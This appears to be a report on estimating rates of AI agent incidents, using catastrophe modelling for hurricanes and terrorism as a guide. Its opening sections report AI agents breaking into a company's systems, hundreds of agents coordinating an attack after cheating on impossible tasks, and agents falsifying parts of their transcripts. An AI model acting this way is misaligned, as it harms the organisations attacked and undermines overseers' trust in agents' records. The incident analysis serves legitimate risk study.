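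The AI Incident Database groups events with the same causes, harms and AI system into a single entry. One entry covers 53 instances of OpenAI agents posting users' images to outside websites. The database's *AI agent system developers* page lists a separate incident in which a single Claude model scanned about 9,000 internet targets during an evaluation and broke into a real company's application. An incident adds one to the total whether it involves one model or 700 agents.

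Suppose OpenAI launched 30,000 agents (METR gives only "tens of thousands"). Counting the single break-in gives a rate of about 33 per million agents, while counting the 700 agents that took part gives about 23,000 per million. Hugging Face's security team would care about the first rate, since it had one intrusion to deal with. A developer would want the second to estimate how readily its agents join an attack, but that rate would be a poor forecast for an agent working alone, because most of the 700 joined an attack that other agents had started.

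### Why a Poisson count fails

The standard model for counting rare events is the Poisson distribution. If incidents occur independently at an average of λ per year, the probability of exactly k in a year is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √λ. An analyst who counts 700 incidents in a year would conclude that the annual average is probably between 650 and 750. If the 700 came from a single episode, this is far too confident. The table compares 700 independent incidents a year with an average of one episode a year, in which 700 agents always take part:

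| | Independent incidents | Episodes of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents involved per year | 700 | 700 |
| Standard deviation | 26 | 700 |
| Chance of a year with none | Practically zero | 37% |
| Chance of a year with 1,400 or more | Practically zero | 26% |

One observed episode is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of anywhere from one episode every 40 years to more than five a year. At 700 agents per episode, that is about 18 to 3,900 agents a year. Treating each agent as an independent incident would give a much narrower range of 650 to 750. But the 700 agents all belong to one episode, so while they provide a lot of information about how it unfolded, they add almost none about how often such episodes happen.

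Failures can depend on each other because they share a cause or because one leads to another, and the July attack involved both. The agents ran on a few related models and shared a piece of infrastructure. The benchmark had also accidentally given many of them impossible tasks, and these agents were usually the ones that looked for a way to cheat. The behaviour then spread, and more than 50 agents had joined the channel within a few hours of the first message. One agent acted as coordinator, and 9 of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received assignments that traced back to it.

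METR found that working together also let the agents reach milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Testers would not have found this by testing one agent in isolation, however many times they repeated the test.

Statisticians can handle clustered events by modelling the number of episodes and the size of each episode separately. They need a consistent rule for what counts as one episode, which the AI Incident Database roughly has, and enough episodes to estimate how their sizes vary. Sizes may vary enormously; TIME, for example, cites an estimate that xAI's Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images of real people an hour. Episodes may also not be independent. OpenAI and Hugging Face strengthened their safeguards after the attack, which should make a repeat less likely, but other attackers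 or agents could learn what works from a published account.

### What reporting duties could add

METR could count the agents because OpenAI gave it about 1,300 transcripts and access to its offices for six days. News reports would not have been enough. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing reporting processes rely on public data and so generally lack what investigators most need, such as the user's prompts, the agent's written reasoning and its browsing history. Internal logs are also imperfect evidence, since METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

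OpenAI cooperated voluntarily, but some reporting is now compulsory. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps* notes that the EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in 2025 and California's SB 53 on 1 January 2026. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the EU requires providers of the models it considers riskiest to report serious incidents to its AI Office. Because both requirements concern severe events, the resulting reports will reveal little about the minor failures that probably make up most incidents. Trout and colleagues propose adding a voluntary, anonymous reporting system run by NIST and modelled on NASA's for aviation safety.

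A second list of incidents would also help estimate how many are missing from the first. Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports of one kind of incident, the AI Incident Database has 30 of that kind, and 12 appear in both. The database then contains 12 of the regulator's 40, or 30%. If it contains 30% of all such incidents, the total is about 100. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking animals one day and checking how many turn up again on another.

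The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Dramatic incidents tend to attract both journalists and regulators, so the true total would probably be above 100. Developers would still need to report how much people use their models, in categories detailed enough to match the incidents, before that total could be turned into a rate.

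## How hurricane models turn engineering into expected losses

Home insurers know how many houses they cover, where the houses are and what each storm has cost them, while AI developers mostly lack comparable records. Yet estimates of future hurricane losses based on those records were badly wrong. The models that replaced them are based partly on engineering tests of buildings, so their developers had to solve much the same problem as anyone estimating a rate of incidents from tests of an AI system.

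Insurers once marked the properties they covered with pins on a map, to avoid having too many in the path of one storm. Churney and Ma (2012), in a history written for the modelling company AIR Worldwide, explain that most had stopped by the 1960s and 1970s because the maps took a lot of time and no major catastrophe had struck for a while. Many companies then estimated hurricane losses from their own past claims. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016), insurers in 1992 were not monitoring their exposure and used premiums to estimate potential losses. An insurer that charged too little on the coast would therefore also underestimate what it could lose there.

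Clark (1986), in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management*, explained that past claims are a poor guide to future losses because severe storms hit any one place so rarely that the population, building codes and repair costs change between them. Similarly, the 1906 San Francisco earthquake cost $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 prices, but some estimates for a repeat exceeded $30 billion.

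Karen Clark instead treated the behaviour of hurricanes as stable, estimated it from weather records, and ran simulated storms over the buildings that insurers covered at the time. In 1987 she founded Applied Insurance Research (later AIR Worldwide) to sell such a model. The industry then believed its largest possible hurricane loss was about $7 billion. The model's estimate was $60 billion, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Karen Clark interview the vital development of cat risk models*.

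### What Hurricane Andrew tested

Hurricane Andrew struck the coast south of Miami on 24 August 1992, and within hours Karen Clark faxed clients an estimate of $13 billion in insured losses. Insurance Journal's *30 Years After Hurricane Andrew, Karen Clark Affirmed Her Models* (2022) reports that the estimate went to about 30 clients, mostly reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) in London. One of them bet Clark five pounds that the cost would not exceed $6 billion. In *If Hurricane Andrew II Hit Miami Today*, Clark recalls an underwriter asking how much "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base" could come to.

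The final figure was $15.5 billion, so the estimate was 16% too low. AIR Worldwide's *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact* attributes $15.0 billion of this to Florida and the rest to Louisiana, which Andrew reached two days after the fax. Churney and Ma report that the storm contributed to the failure of 11 insurers and drained capital from about 30 more. Johnson's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017) recounts that much of the industry had not used the model before Andrew. Catastrophe models spread quickly afterwards.

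The faxed estimate tested only part of the model, because by the time Clark ran it, meteorologists knew where Andrew had come ashore and roughly how strong it was. The estimate depended on the simulated winds, the vulnerability functions and the data on insured property. Its accuracy suggests that these parts were about right for this storm, or that their errors cancelled out.

Hurricane Andrew was not evidence of how often such storms strike. The model's event set already contained Florida hurricanes costing more than $40 billion, and in November 1992 Clark wrote in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that Andrew was far from the "Big One". That may well have been right, but one storm can't confirm how often larger ones occur.

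### From landfall rates to the wind at an address

Clark's 1986 paper sets out the steps, and Johnson reports Clark's view that the structure of the models has not fundamentally changed since.

The first step is to draw the number of hurricanes that reach the US coast in a simulated year. Between 1900 and 1985 there were 113 landfalls. Twenty-six of those years had none, 29 had one, and 13 had three or more. Clark fitted a negative binomial distribution to these counts, which allows for more variation between years than the Poisson distribution does.

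The model then assigns each storm a landfall location. A stretch of coast with no hurricane in the record can still be hit, so Clark divided the coast into segments of 50 nautical miles and replaced each segment's count with a weighted average over 11 neighbouring segments. A landfall therefore raises the estimated rate for nearby towns as well as the town it hit.

The model then draws four more values to describe the storm: its central pressure (lower pressure means stronger winds), the distance from its centre to its strongest winds, its forward speed, and the angle at which it crosses the coast. The distributions of these values vary along the coast, partly because hurricanes tend to weaken further north. Meteorologists set limits on the values so that the model would not produce impossible storms.

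The model uses these values to calculate the wind field, which is the wind speed at each location as the storm passes. Clark's version did this for each postcode. Winds weaken with distance from the band of strongest winds. They also weaken with time since landfall, because a hurricane draws its energy from warm water. Current models also account for trees and buildings, which slow the wind near the surface.

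The most important input depends on the storm. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025), the rulebook of the state panel that reviews these models, demonstrates this. Knowing the exact distance from the hurricane's centre to its strongest winds would remove about 89% of the variance in the estimated loss for a category 5 hurricane, the strongest class, but 17% for a category 1 hurricane.

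### From wind to damage

For one type of house, a vulnerability function might give an expected damage of 1% of the building's value in a 90 mph wind, 10% at 120 mph and 60% at 160 mph.

Engineers can build such a function from the parts of a house. They test a scale model of the house in a wind tunnel to measure the pressure on each area of roof and wall. Pressure rises with the square of wind speed, so a wind of 140 miles per hour pushes about twice as hard as one of 100. They also load real roof panels, windows and fastenings until the parts break. Together, these tests give the probability that each part fails at each wind speed. The parts also affect one another. Once a window breaks, wind enters and pushes the roof up from inside, and rain ruins the rooms. Someone then has to estimate the cost of repairing all this damage.

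Laboratory tests leave out factors such as poor workmanship, rot, and debris from the neighbour's roof. Engineers fill some of these gaps with judgement and by inspecting buildings after storms, and insurance claims fill the rest. Suppose the engineering estimate is 10% damage at 120 miles per hour, but insurers paid an average of 14% where the wind reached that speed. The simplest correction is to multiply the estimate by 1.4, which plays the same role as the transfer factor for attacks on an AI system. The engineering work is still needed to give the shape of the curve at wind speeds for which there are no claims.

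Lloyd's *External Catastrophe Model Validation* (2012), an illustrative example for insurers in the Lloyd's market, describes how the modelling company RMS combined claims data with engineering in version 11 of its US hurricane model. Where RMS had enough claims from individual addresses, as for low-rise masonry houses, it developed vulnerability functions specific to that type of building. For other buildings it relied on analytical models, building codes and engineering judgement. RMS then compared modelled with actual losses for several insurers and storms, and revised the functions where necessary.

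Claims from Hurricane Ike, which hit Texas in 2008, led to one such revision. After studying them and reanalysing older claims, RMS raised the vulnerability its model assigned to school buildings. It attributed the extra damage to features such as gyms, large windows and outdoor playing fields, and advised insurers to apply the new vulnerability function to every building on a school site.

Lloyd's gives the example of a fictional insurer for which the change raises schools from 14% to 18% of average annual loss. The insurer then codes each building by its use, so that a school's offices count as offices and its sports hall as a place of entertainment. The schools' share falls to 15%, closer to the company's own claims experience. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate a common problem with such corrections, which is that an average over a mixed group may not suit a particular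 member of it.

Claims are also an imperfect measure of damage. Florida's reviewers check how modellers account for the damage level at which an insurer writes off a house, losses that wind and flood caused together, and the legal environment. If lawsuits push up settlements in one state, a function fitted to claims from that state will overstate losses elsewhere.

AI testing has plenty of laboratory data but very little data comparable to insurance claims. Gray Swan's contestants made millions of attack attempts, whereas OpenAI could calibrate its scores on difficult prompts against only three earlier releases.

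### From damage to annual losses

The last step applies the terms of each policy. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 and its owner pays the first $6,000 of any damage. If a storm destroys 10% of the value, the insurer pays $24,000. The model has to apply this deductible to the whole spread of possible damage, because applying it to the average can give a very different answer. If nine such houses in ten escape unharmed and the tenth loses 10% of its value, the average damage is $3,000, so applying the deductible to the average would predict that the insurer pays nothing. The insurer actually pays $24,000 for the tenth house, or $2,400 per house on average.

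Adding up the payments on all policies gives one loss for each simulated storm. Real event sets contain thousands of storms, but three classes are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Storm class | Annual rate | Loss per storm | Rate × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.10 (once in 10 years) | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Severe | 0.02 (once in 50 years) | $10 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Extreme | 0.004 (once in 250 years) | $50 billion | $0.2 billion |

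The average annual loss is the sum of the last column, $0.5 billion. If storms occur independently, the chance of at least one storm costing $10 billion or more in a year is 1 − e^(−0.024), or 2.4%.

Extreme storms account for 40% of the average annual loss, but about two-thirds of 100-year records would contain none. An insurer with a record that contained none would probably put its average annual loss nearer $0.3 billion. If the true rate of extreme storms were twice as high, the average annual loss would be $0.7 billion, but 45% of 100-year records would still contain none, so an insurer could barely distinguish the two rates from a century of claims.

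Under the same assumption of independence, the variance of the annual loss is the sum of each rate multiplied by the square of the loss:

0.10 × 1² + 0.02 × 10² + 0.004 × 50² = 12.1

The standard deviation is therefore about $3.5 billion, seven times the mean. An average over 100 years of real losses has a standard error equal to 70% of the true mean. Over 2,000 simulated years, the number in Clark's paper, the standard error is 16%. Reducing it to 2.5%, the limit Florida now sets for modelled losses in each county, would take about 77,000 simulated years.

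A computer can easily simulate those years, but they all use the same assumed rate of 0.004. If that rate is wrong, simulating more years gives a more precise estimate that is still wrong. Running the same AI test prompts thousands of times has the same limitation.

### Checking the parts separately

Nobody can check an average annual loss directly. Clark acknowledged in 1986 that there were no actual data to compare with the model's output, and that chance affects each storm too much for even a good model to match every loss. Clark's answer was to test the physical and engineering assumptions separately. Modellers now divide the testing into more parts.

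Modelers compare simulated landfalls with the historical record. The Florida Commission's list has 75 hurricanes making landfall in the state in 125 years, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 25%. Only three were category 5, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about one in 200 years to one in 14 years. North-east Florida had no landfall above category 2 in that period.

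Modellers simulate a past hurricane's wind field and compare it with measurements from weather stations, after adjusting for height, terrain and each instrument's averaging period. Lloyd's reports that RMS had ten times as many wind observations for version 11 as for the previous version. Reliable data on how hurricanes weaken inland came from only a few storms, so RMS added over 1,000 years of landfalls from a numerical weather simulation. As a result, some simulated storms carried damaging winds further inland than before.

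To check a model's damage estimates, modellers run a past storm over the properties an insurer covered at the time and compare modelled losses with claims, separately for wood-frame and masonry houses. One storm can provide a lot of data. Churney and Ma report that Hurricane Andrew damaged or destroyed more than 125,000 homes. But an error in the simulated winds would affect all of those homes, so they are not independent tests. Similarly, the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to one episode.

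| Part of the model | Evidence available |
|---|---|
| Rate of all Florida landfalls | 75 storms in 125 years |
| Rate of category 5 landfalls in Florida | 3 storms in 125 years |
| Weakening of storms inland | Reliable data from a few storms |
| Wind speeds near the coast | Many station, radar and aircraft readings, mostly recent |
| Damage to ordinary houses in Florida | Many thousands of claims, from a small number of storms |
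| Damage to commercial buildings | Less detailed claims |
| Damage in the north-eastern states | Few claims or none |

RMS reflected the last difference by supplying low and high alternatives to its standard vulnerability functions. The range between them was narrowest in Florida and widest in the north-east.

The parts of the model need separate checks because their errors can cancel. If the simulated winds are too weak and the vulnerability function is too steep, the model may reproduce the total loss from a past storm and still be badly wrong about the next one. A modeller who corrects the vulnerability function using claims from a storm, but has the wrong winds for that storm, will create offsetting errors of this kind.

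Even a check that sounds comprehensive may test only one part. Lloyd's reproduces the average annual losses that four modelling companies reported for homes in Florida, first using only the hurricanes in the historical record and then using their full event sets:

| Company | Historical storms | Full event set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS (version 11) | $2.67 billion | $3.47 billion | 1.30 |
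| AIR | $2.84 billion | $3.62 billion | 1.27 |
| EQECAT | $3.26 billion | $3.99 billion | 1.22 |
| ARA | $4.13 billion | $5.28 billion | 1.28 |

RMS explains the gap by saying that 110 years are too few to include every kind of extreme storm. That is plausible, since the three-class example produces a gap for the same reason. However, the historical column shows modelled losses from real storms, not claims that insurers paid. Both columns therefore depend on the same vulnerability functions, and an error in those functions would barely change the ratio. The historical figures also differ between companies by up to 55%. Since the storms are largely the same, most of that difference probably comes from the wind and damage parts of the models.

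### Florida's review of the models

Florida's legislature created the Commission in 1995 to decide which methods insurers could use to justify the rates they charge homeowners. An insurer applying for a rate change must use a method the Commission has accepted, and may not adjust it. The Commission revises its standards every two years. The 2025 edition has 38 standards, covering meteorology, statistics, vulnerability, actuarial calculations, software and general matters such as staff qualifications. A new standard requires modellers to document their use of AI.

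The standard for vulnerability functions requires both insurance claims and engineering analysis, and the analysis needs support from laboratory tests, field tests or inspections after storms. Another standard requires unbiased estimates of past losses for more than two insurers, including the state-backed Citizens, and for recent hurricanes such as Irma, Michael and Ian. A good match with Irma's losses is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy if the modeller used claims from Irma to set the vulnerability functions. Modellers may keep their detailed comparison with Citizens' claims secret.

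To protect their trade secrets, modelling companies refused to reveal their methods in public meetings that competitors could attend, so the Commission sends a team of specialists to their offices. One *Professional Team Report* (2025) covers a four-day visit to Clark's present company in February 2025. Another *Professional Team Report* (2025) covers three days in May with the researchers behind Florida's public model. In June the Commission accepted the latest version of the RMS model, now owned by Moody's. This allows insurers to use the model in residential rate filings, according to *Moody's releases Version 25 of North Atlantic Hurricane Models for insurance applications* (Mixides, 2025). Companies had until 1 November 2026 to apply for review under the 2025 standards. The visits are due between January and April 2027, and the votes between May and July.

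When the Commission finds a model "accurate", it means that the model meets its standards, and it says explicitly that the word can't mean exact agreement with known facts. Acceptance is therefore evidence that a model was built carefully and agrees reasonably well with past storms, but it doesn't include a measured forecast error. In 2006, RMS submitted a model based on a five-year hurricane forecast but later withdrew it from review, and by 2009 the Commission had not accepted a model of this kind from any company, as Clark noted in an article for the Society of Actuaries (2009). In November 2025, five of the Commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those for meteorology and statistics, although the visiting team has specialists in both.

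### Lloyd's advice to insurers that buy a model

A model that passes Florida's review may still be wrong for a particular insurer. The Lloyd's example is for insurers that want to use an outside model to calculate how much capital they need under Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rules. Its three steps are to understand the model, relate it to the insurer's own portfolio, and recommend how to use it. The insurer should keep the vendor's facts separate from its own opinions and match its effort to how much it could lose.

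The fictional insurer closely examines the functions for schools but doesn't check those for factories or farms, because it covers very few of either. A business buying an AI agent could likewise start with the published test results for the tasks it plans to give the agent.

The insurer also tries to compare the model with its own losses, but finds this surprisingly hard because its business has changed. Of the ten clients that cost it most in Hurricane Rita in 2005, six are no longer in its portfolio. It has also shifted its coverage away from the beach and changed its deductibles. It therefore compares the model with losses for the whole industry instead.

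## Where hurricane models failed

From 2004 onwards, hurricane models went wrong in three ways. Modellers forecast more landfalls than occurred, underestimated how badly a given wind would damage some buildings, and left out some causes of loss, such as the failure of a levee. If the assumed rate of every class of storm is 40% too high, so is the estimated average annual loss. If the vulnerability function for schools is too low, only the estimated losses from schools are wrong. A missing cause of loss adds nothing to any simulated year, so running the model for longer won't reveal it.

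### Five-year forecasts

The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 cost US insurers over $80 billion, according to Clark's article for the Society of Actuaries. Until then, modellers had based landfall rates on records since about 1900. But the Atlantic had produced 8.5 hurricanes a year since 1995, compared with an average of 6.2 since 1950. If this higher rate continued, the average landfall rate over the past century would be too low for the next few years. In 2006 the three main modelling companies, RMS, AIR Worldwide and EQECAT, released "near-term" models with landfall rates for the following five years.

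RMS used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period* (Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood, 2007) describes how the company convened four hurricane scientists in October 2005. The panel first estimated that the whole Atlantic would have 3.9 major hurricanes (category 3 or above) a year, giving 90% weight to the average since 1995 and 10% to the average since 1950. For US landfalls, each scientist gave the probability that the true rate exceeded certain levels, such as the long-term average. RMS converted the answers into rates, which averaged 2.1 landfalls a year, 0.9 of them major, compared with long-term averages of 1.70 and 0.66.

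As a check, RMS multiplied the 3.9 major Atlantic hurricanes a year by 27%, the average share that had reached the US coast at that strength since 1950, and got about one a year. But from 1995 to 2003 the share was only about 10%, which would have made the forecast 0.4 a year, below the long-term average.

Panel members later described the meeting less favourably than RMS did. Claims Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006) quotes RMS as saying that the four had agreed unanimously on a higher landfall rate. Jim Elsner, one of the four, said in St. John's *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (2010) that "we were just winging it". He had wanted to discuss where the storms would go, but the facilitator said there was no time. Kerry Emanuel, another member, said he would have been more sceptical had he known then what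 he knew later. St. John also reports that RMS withdrew the model from Florida's review because the reviewers planned to reject it. Among other objections, they questioned how RMS had picked its scientists and why it had invited so few.

AIR forecast sea temperatures for the next five years and adjusted its simulated storms using the statistical relationship between those temperatures and hurricane risk in each region. Elsner and Emanuel reviewed this method too, so the agreement between the two companies was less independent than it looked. AIR Worldwide's *White Paper Cautions Against Over-reliance on Near-term View of Hurricane Risk* (2006) advised insurers to use the new version only to test how sensitive their results were, and to keep the standard model for everything else. RMS told its clients to manage their risks using the higher rates.

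All three companies initially forecast losses above the long-term average, by 40% for AIR and RMS and about 35% for EQECAT. In 2007 AIR stopped forecasting sea temperatures and instead estimated the risk in a typical warm-ocean year, which cut its increase to 16%.

### Four landfalls in five years

Clark later compared the forecasts with the outcome. She was running AIR when it released its near-term model, but by 2008 she headed a consultancy that competed with the modelling companies. The five-year totals below come from Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co*.

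| | Long-term average | AIR | EQECAT | RMS | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US landfalls, 2006–2008 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Insured losses, 2006–2008 | $30 billion | $37.2 billion | $40.8 billion | $42.0 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Insured losses, 2006–2010 | $50 billion | $60.4 billion | $68.2 billion | $67.2 billion | $15.2 billion |

Clark derived each company's landfall forecast by raising the long-term average by the increase in losses that the company forecast. This gives RMS 7.2 landfalls in three years, although its panel's rate of 2.1 a year gives only 6.3.

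The loss forecasts look terrible, but the long-term average did badly too, at more than three times the actual figure over the five years. Annual hurricane losses vary so much that five years of data are weak evidence about the long-term average.

Landfall counts are a better test of frequency. Under the Poisson distribution, the probability of exactly four landfalls in three years is 17.2% if the true average is 5.1 and 8.4% if it is 7.2. The outcome therefore favours the long-term average by about two to one:

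(5.1 / 7.2)⁴ × e^(7.2 − 5.1) ≈ 2.1

Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 67% confident in the long-term one. If RMS's forecast was really 6.3, the likelihood ratio favoring the long-term rate drops to 1.4.

No hurricane reached the US coast in 2009 or 2010. Only four did over the full five years, a count about three times as likely under the long-term average as under the panel's rate. None of the four was a major hurricane, and counting major and weaker hurricanes separately raises the ratio to about four to one. This is modest evidence for the long-term average. The country was lucky under either rate, since even the long-term average gave only a 7% chance of four or fewer landfalls in five years.

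RMS defended itself similarly, saying in PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that its model estimates the average number of landfalls and does not predict the number in a particular five-year period. *RMS Responds to the Sarasota Herald-Tribune* (Pielke, 2010) reproduces a letter in which the company's chief executive called the actual count one sample from a broad distribution. EQECAT's David Smith pointed out that the start date matters greatly. US hurricane losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010, but about $15 billion a year from 2004 to 2010, above the near-term models' $12 billion to $13 billion.

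The statistical point is sound, but Smith's longer period includes the two seasons that prompted the companies to raise their rates, and forecasts usually look good when tested on the data that prompted them.

Five years were too few to confirm or refute the forecast. If the true rate were either 1.7 or 2.1 landfalls a year, it would typically take about 70 years of landfall counts to favour the right rate by 20 to one. But St. John reports that at least six reinsurers were already pricing contracts on the new numbers by January 2006, months before RMS released the model. The rating agency A.M. Best also adopted the five-year view for its test of insurers' finances, and the industry would have needed another $82 billion to pass.

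### Can a short forecast beat the long-term average?

Pielke (2009) concluded in *United States hurricane landfalls and damages* that no one- to five-year forecast issued in advance had yet proved better than the long-term average.

The models struggled partly because a busy Atlantic season does not reliably produce US landfalls. Between 1966 and 2008, the correlation between the number of Atlantic hurricanes and the number of US landfalls was 0.52, so the first accounted for only about 27% of the variation in the second. Pielke tested an idealised forecast for 2000 to 2008 that used the actual number of Atlantic storms and assumed that the usual share would strike the United States as hurricanes. It beat the long-term average in five years out of nine. In Canadian Underwriter's *RMS fires back at report criticizing near-term hurricane models* (2011), RMS acknowledged that the link between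 Atlantic activity and landfalls remained an open question. Forecasting AI incidents from the number of attack tools in circulation would depend on a similar link between activity that is easy to count and the events that cause losses.

The number of forecasts is another difficulty. Pielke cites a set of 20 models whose forecasts ran from 8% below the long-term average to 43% above it. At least one is almost certain to predict the next five years better than the average does, and its users may mistake luck for skill. Pielke found a chance correlation of 0.33 between the number of goals in the English FA Cup final and the damage in the following hurricane season. He recommends starting from the long-term record, openly labelling any departure from it as a hedge, and stating the reasons.

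Pielke was already a critic of the five-year forecasts when he took part in RMS's 2008 elicitation. RMS asked seven experts to rank 39 forecasting models, and the combined result was 0.8 major landfalls a year. Pielke then ranked the same models with random numbers and, according to St. John, got nearly the same answer. The choice of models had largely determined the forecast before the experts ranked them. This also undermines RMS's argument that its forecasts deserved some trust because they had barely changed from one group of experts to the next.

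St. John reports that RMS had removed the human element from its method by autumn 2010, though it kept the five-year view. In a later defence, published in InsuranceERM's *RMS responds to AIR's attack on hurricane risk modelling*, RMS describes an ensemble of forecasts scored against the whole historical record and offers clients a long-term alternative.

### Roofs that failed in weaker winds

Hurricane Ike exposed a different error in 2008. Much of the loss occurred in Harris County, which contains Houston, even though winds there reached only 60 to 90 miles per hour. Kistler (2011), in *RMS Version 2011 Atlantic Hurricane Models Update*, reports that the outer shells of buildings, and roofs in particular, failed at lower wind speeds than engineering principles and building codes predicted. The models already included wind, but their vulnerability functions were wrong, so a better landfall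 rate would not have corrected the error.

RMS collected more than $2 billion of claims from individual addresses. Besides the change for schools, it increased the number of US regions with their own functions from six to fourteen.

The claims also showed that some insurers had undervalued apartment buildings by as much as 40% to 50%, a problem that is easy to confuse with weak roofs. Suppose an insurer lists a $10 million building at $5 million and a storm destroys a tenth of it. The $1 million claim looks like 20% damage. A vulnerability function fitted to that claim will be twice as high as it should be, and the model will overestimate losses for any insurer that records its values correctly.

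### Losses that nobody had modelled

When Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast in August 2005, the modelling companies first estimated insured losses of $15 billion to $25 billion, Insurance Journal (2005) reported. On 10 September, RMS raised its estimate to as much as $60 billion. The eventual cost was about $40 billion, according to St. John. That was 1.6 to 2.7 times the first estimates, while the top of RMS's revised range was 50% too high.

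Most of the models focused on wind, but water did much of the damage. Naik (2025), in *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers*, writes that the models overestimated the strength of New Orleans's levees and did not fully account for storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore. Some also left out the income that businesses lose while closed.

AIR Worldwide's model covered storm surge but not inland flooding, because most insurers did not cover inland flooding. This was sensible until a whole city flooded and it became unclear which losses the courts would make insurers pay. AIR responded by estimating the total water damage separately, so that each insurer could apply its own assumption about the share it would owe.

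The modellers and their critics disagreed about who was to blame. In Canadian Underwriter's *Katrina indicates shortfalls of cat models*, an RMS executive called insurers' data on their properties "outdated, incomplete, poorly resolved and miscoded". Clark argued in Carrier Management (2015) that missing data, such as floating casinos that insurers had not entered, did not explain all of the error. Both claims are probably right. Naik quotes Clark as saying that insurers' 2005 values for commercial buildings were "woefully inadequate" and that the data are still astonishingly poor. Her explanation is that correct values would raise the modelled losses and probably the premiums.

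RMS's old model estimated surge from a storm's characteristics at landfall. Katrina had weakened to category 3 by then, but it still had the surge of a category 5 storm because the water had built up at sea. According to Kistler, RMS replaced the model in 2011 with one that simulates wind and water together over the storm's whole life and simulates flooding further inland. A year later, Hurricane Sandy's surge flooded parts of New York City. Clark still thought the uncertainty around loss estimates was about as wide as before Katrina, according to ProgramBusiness.

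Another omission was the rise in repair costs after a large disaster, when builders and materials are scarce. Insurers call this demand surge. A model that adds up the damage house by house at normal prices leaves it out, and claims from small storms don't show it. If prices rise by 20%, a storm that would have caused $10 billion in losses causes $12 billion, even if every vulnerability function is correct. AIR's study of claims from 2004, described in Claims Journal (2005), found that the effect was stronger because several storms had struck the same area within a short time. AIR then gave insurers a factor for raising their estimates of total losses after such clusters. RMS also revised its allowance for rising costs in 2006, using claims from 2004 and 2005.

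### Ian, Helene and Milton

More recent estimates have also been far off, sometimes in the other direction. The table compares early estimates with later totals from PCS, a service that compiles insurers' losses. KCC is Clark's current company, and Verisk is AIR's parent company.

| Storm | Early estimates of insured losses | Later PCS total |
|---|---|---|
| Ian (2022) | Verisk $42–57 billion, KCC $63 billion, RMS $53–74 billion | $49.4 billion |
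| Helene (2024) | RMS $8–14 billion | $15.3 billion |
| Milton (2024) | Verisk $30–50 billion, KCC $36 billion | $17.1 billion |

The PCS total for Hurricane Ian, reported in Insurance Insider ILS's *PCS Ian loss estimate inches up but remains sub-$50bn*, falls within Verisk's range (Verisk, 2022). It is below the whole range from RMS (2022), whose best estimate was $67 billion, and below KCC's estimate, which also covered the Caribbean (Carrier Management, 2022). But the PCS total leaves out the cost of investigating and contesting claims. Insurance Insider ILS calculated that adding this cost and some public flood claims to an earlier PCS figure would bring the loss close to $60 billion. Some of the apparent error therefore comes from different definitions of a loss.

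Verisk's range of estimated losses from Hurricane Ian left out the cost of lawsuits, which wind tunnel tests can't measure. Verisk warned that lawsuits could help push the total above $60 billion.

The errors for Milton were larger. The KCC estimate, reported in Claims Journal's *Moody’s Says Insured Losses for Helene and Milton to Hit $35B-Plus* (2024), was about twice the total in Insurance Insider's *PCS cuts its Hurricane Milton loss estimate to $17.1bn*. Even the low end of Verisk's (2024) range was 75% too high. Differences in definition would have to be very large to explain these gaps.

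Helene, which hit Florida about two weeks before Milton, cost slightly more than the top of RMS's range. RMS estimated the two storms' combined cost at $35 billion to $55 billion (Insurance Journal, *Combined Losses From Milton and Helene to Be $35B-$55B*, 2024). The PCS total for both was $32.4 billion, a little below that range. Subtracting RMS's estimate for Helene leaves roughly $27 billion to $41 billion for Milton, far above the PCS figure. RMS's estimates were too low for Helene and too high for Milton, so checking only the combined total would have hidden most of the error.

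Helene also caused severe flooding far inland, including in the North Carolina mountains. Naik reports that many homeowners there had no flood insurance because they lived outside the official flood zones, and that insurers offered little cover because they struggled to calculate the risk to individual houses. Clark calls this a Catch-22, since insurers won't sell cover without a good model. Flood damage to an uninsured house doesn't lead to a claim, so a model could match insurers' payments for Helene exactly and still miss much of the destruction.

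## How terrorism models assign a frequency to attacks

After 11 September 2001, insurers needed to estimate how many terrorist attacks to expect each year, but they had very few past attacks to count. Hurricane modellers had a century of US landfalls, so they could argue over whether to expect 1.7 or 2.1 a year. Seaquist (2011) recalls in *Assessing Terrorism Risk Ten Years After 9/11* that most commercial policies had covered terrorism essentially for free, because earlier attacks in the United States were small enough to treat as a cost of doing business. Insurers had also given little attention to how much they covered around any one likely target. The 2001 attacks cost them over $40 billion, most of it for losses on a site of about 16 acres.

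*Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023) puts the property and business-interruption losses from the September 11 attacks at $21 billion in 2005 prices. Insurers could not have foreseen a loss that large from past claims. The next costliest terrorist attack, a bomb in London in the 1990s, had cost them $1 billion.

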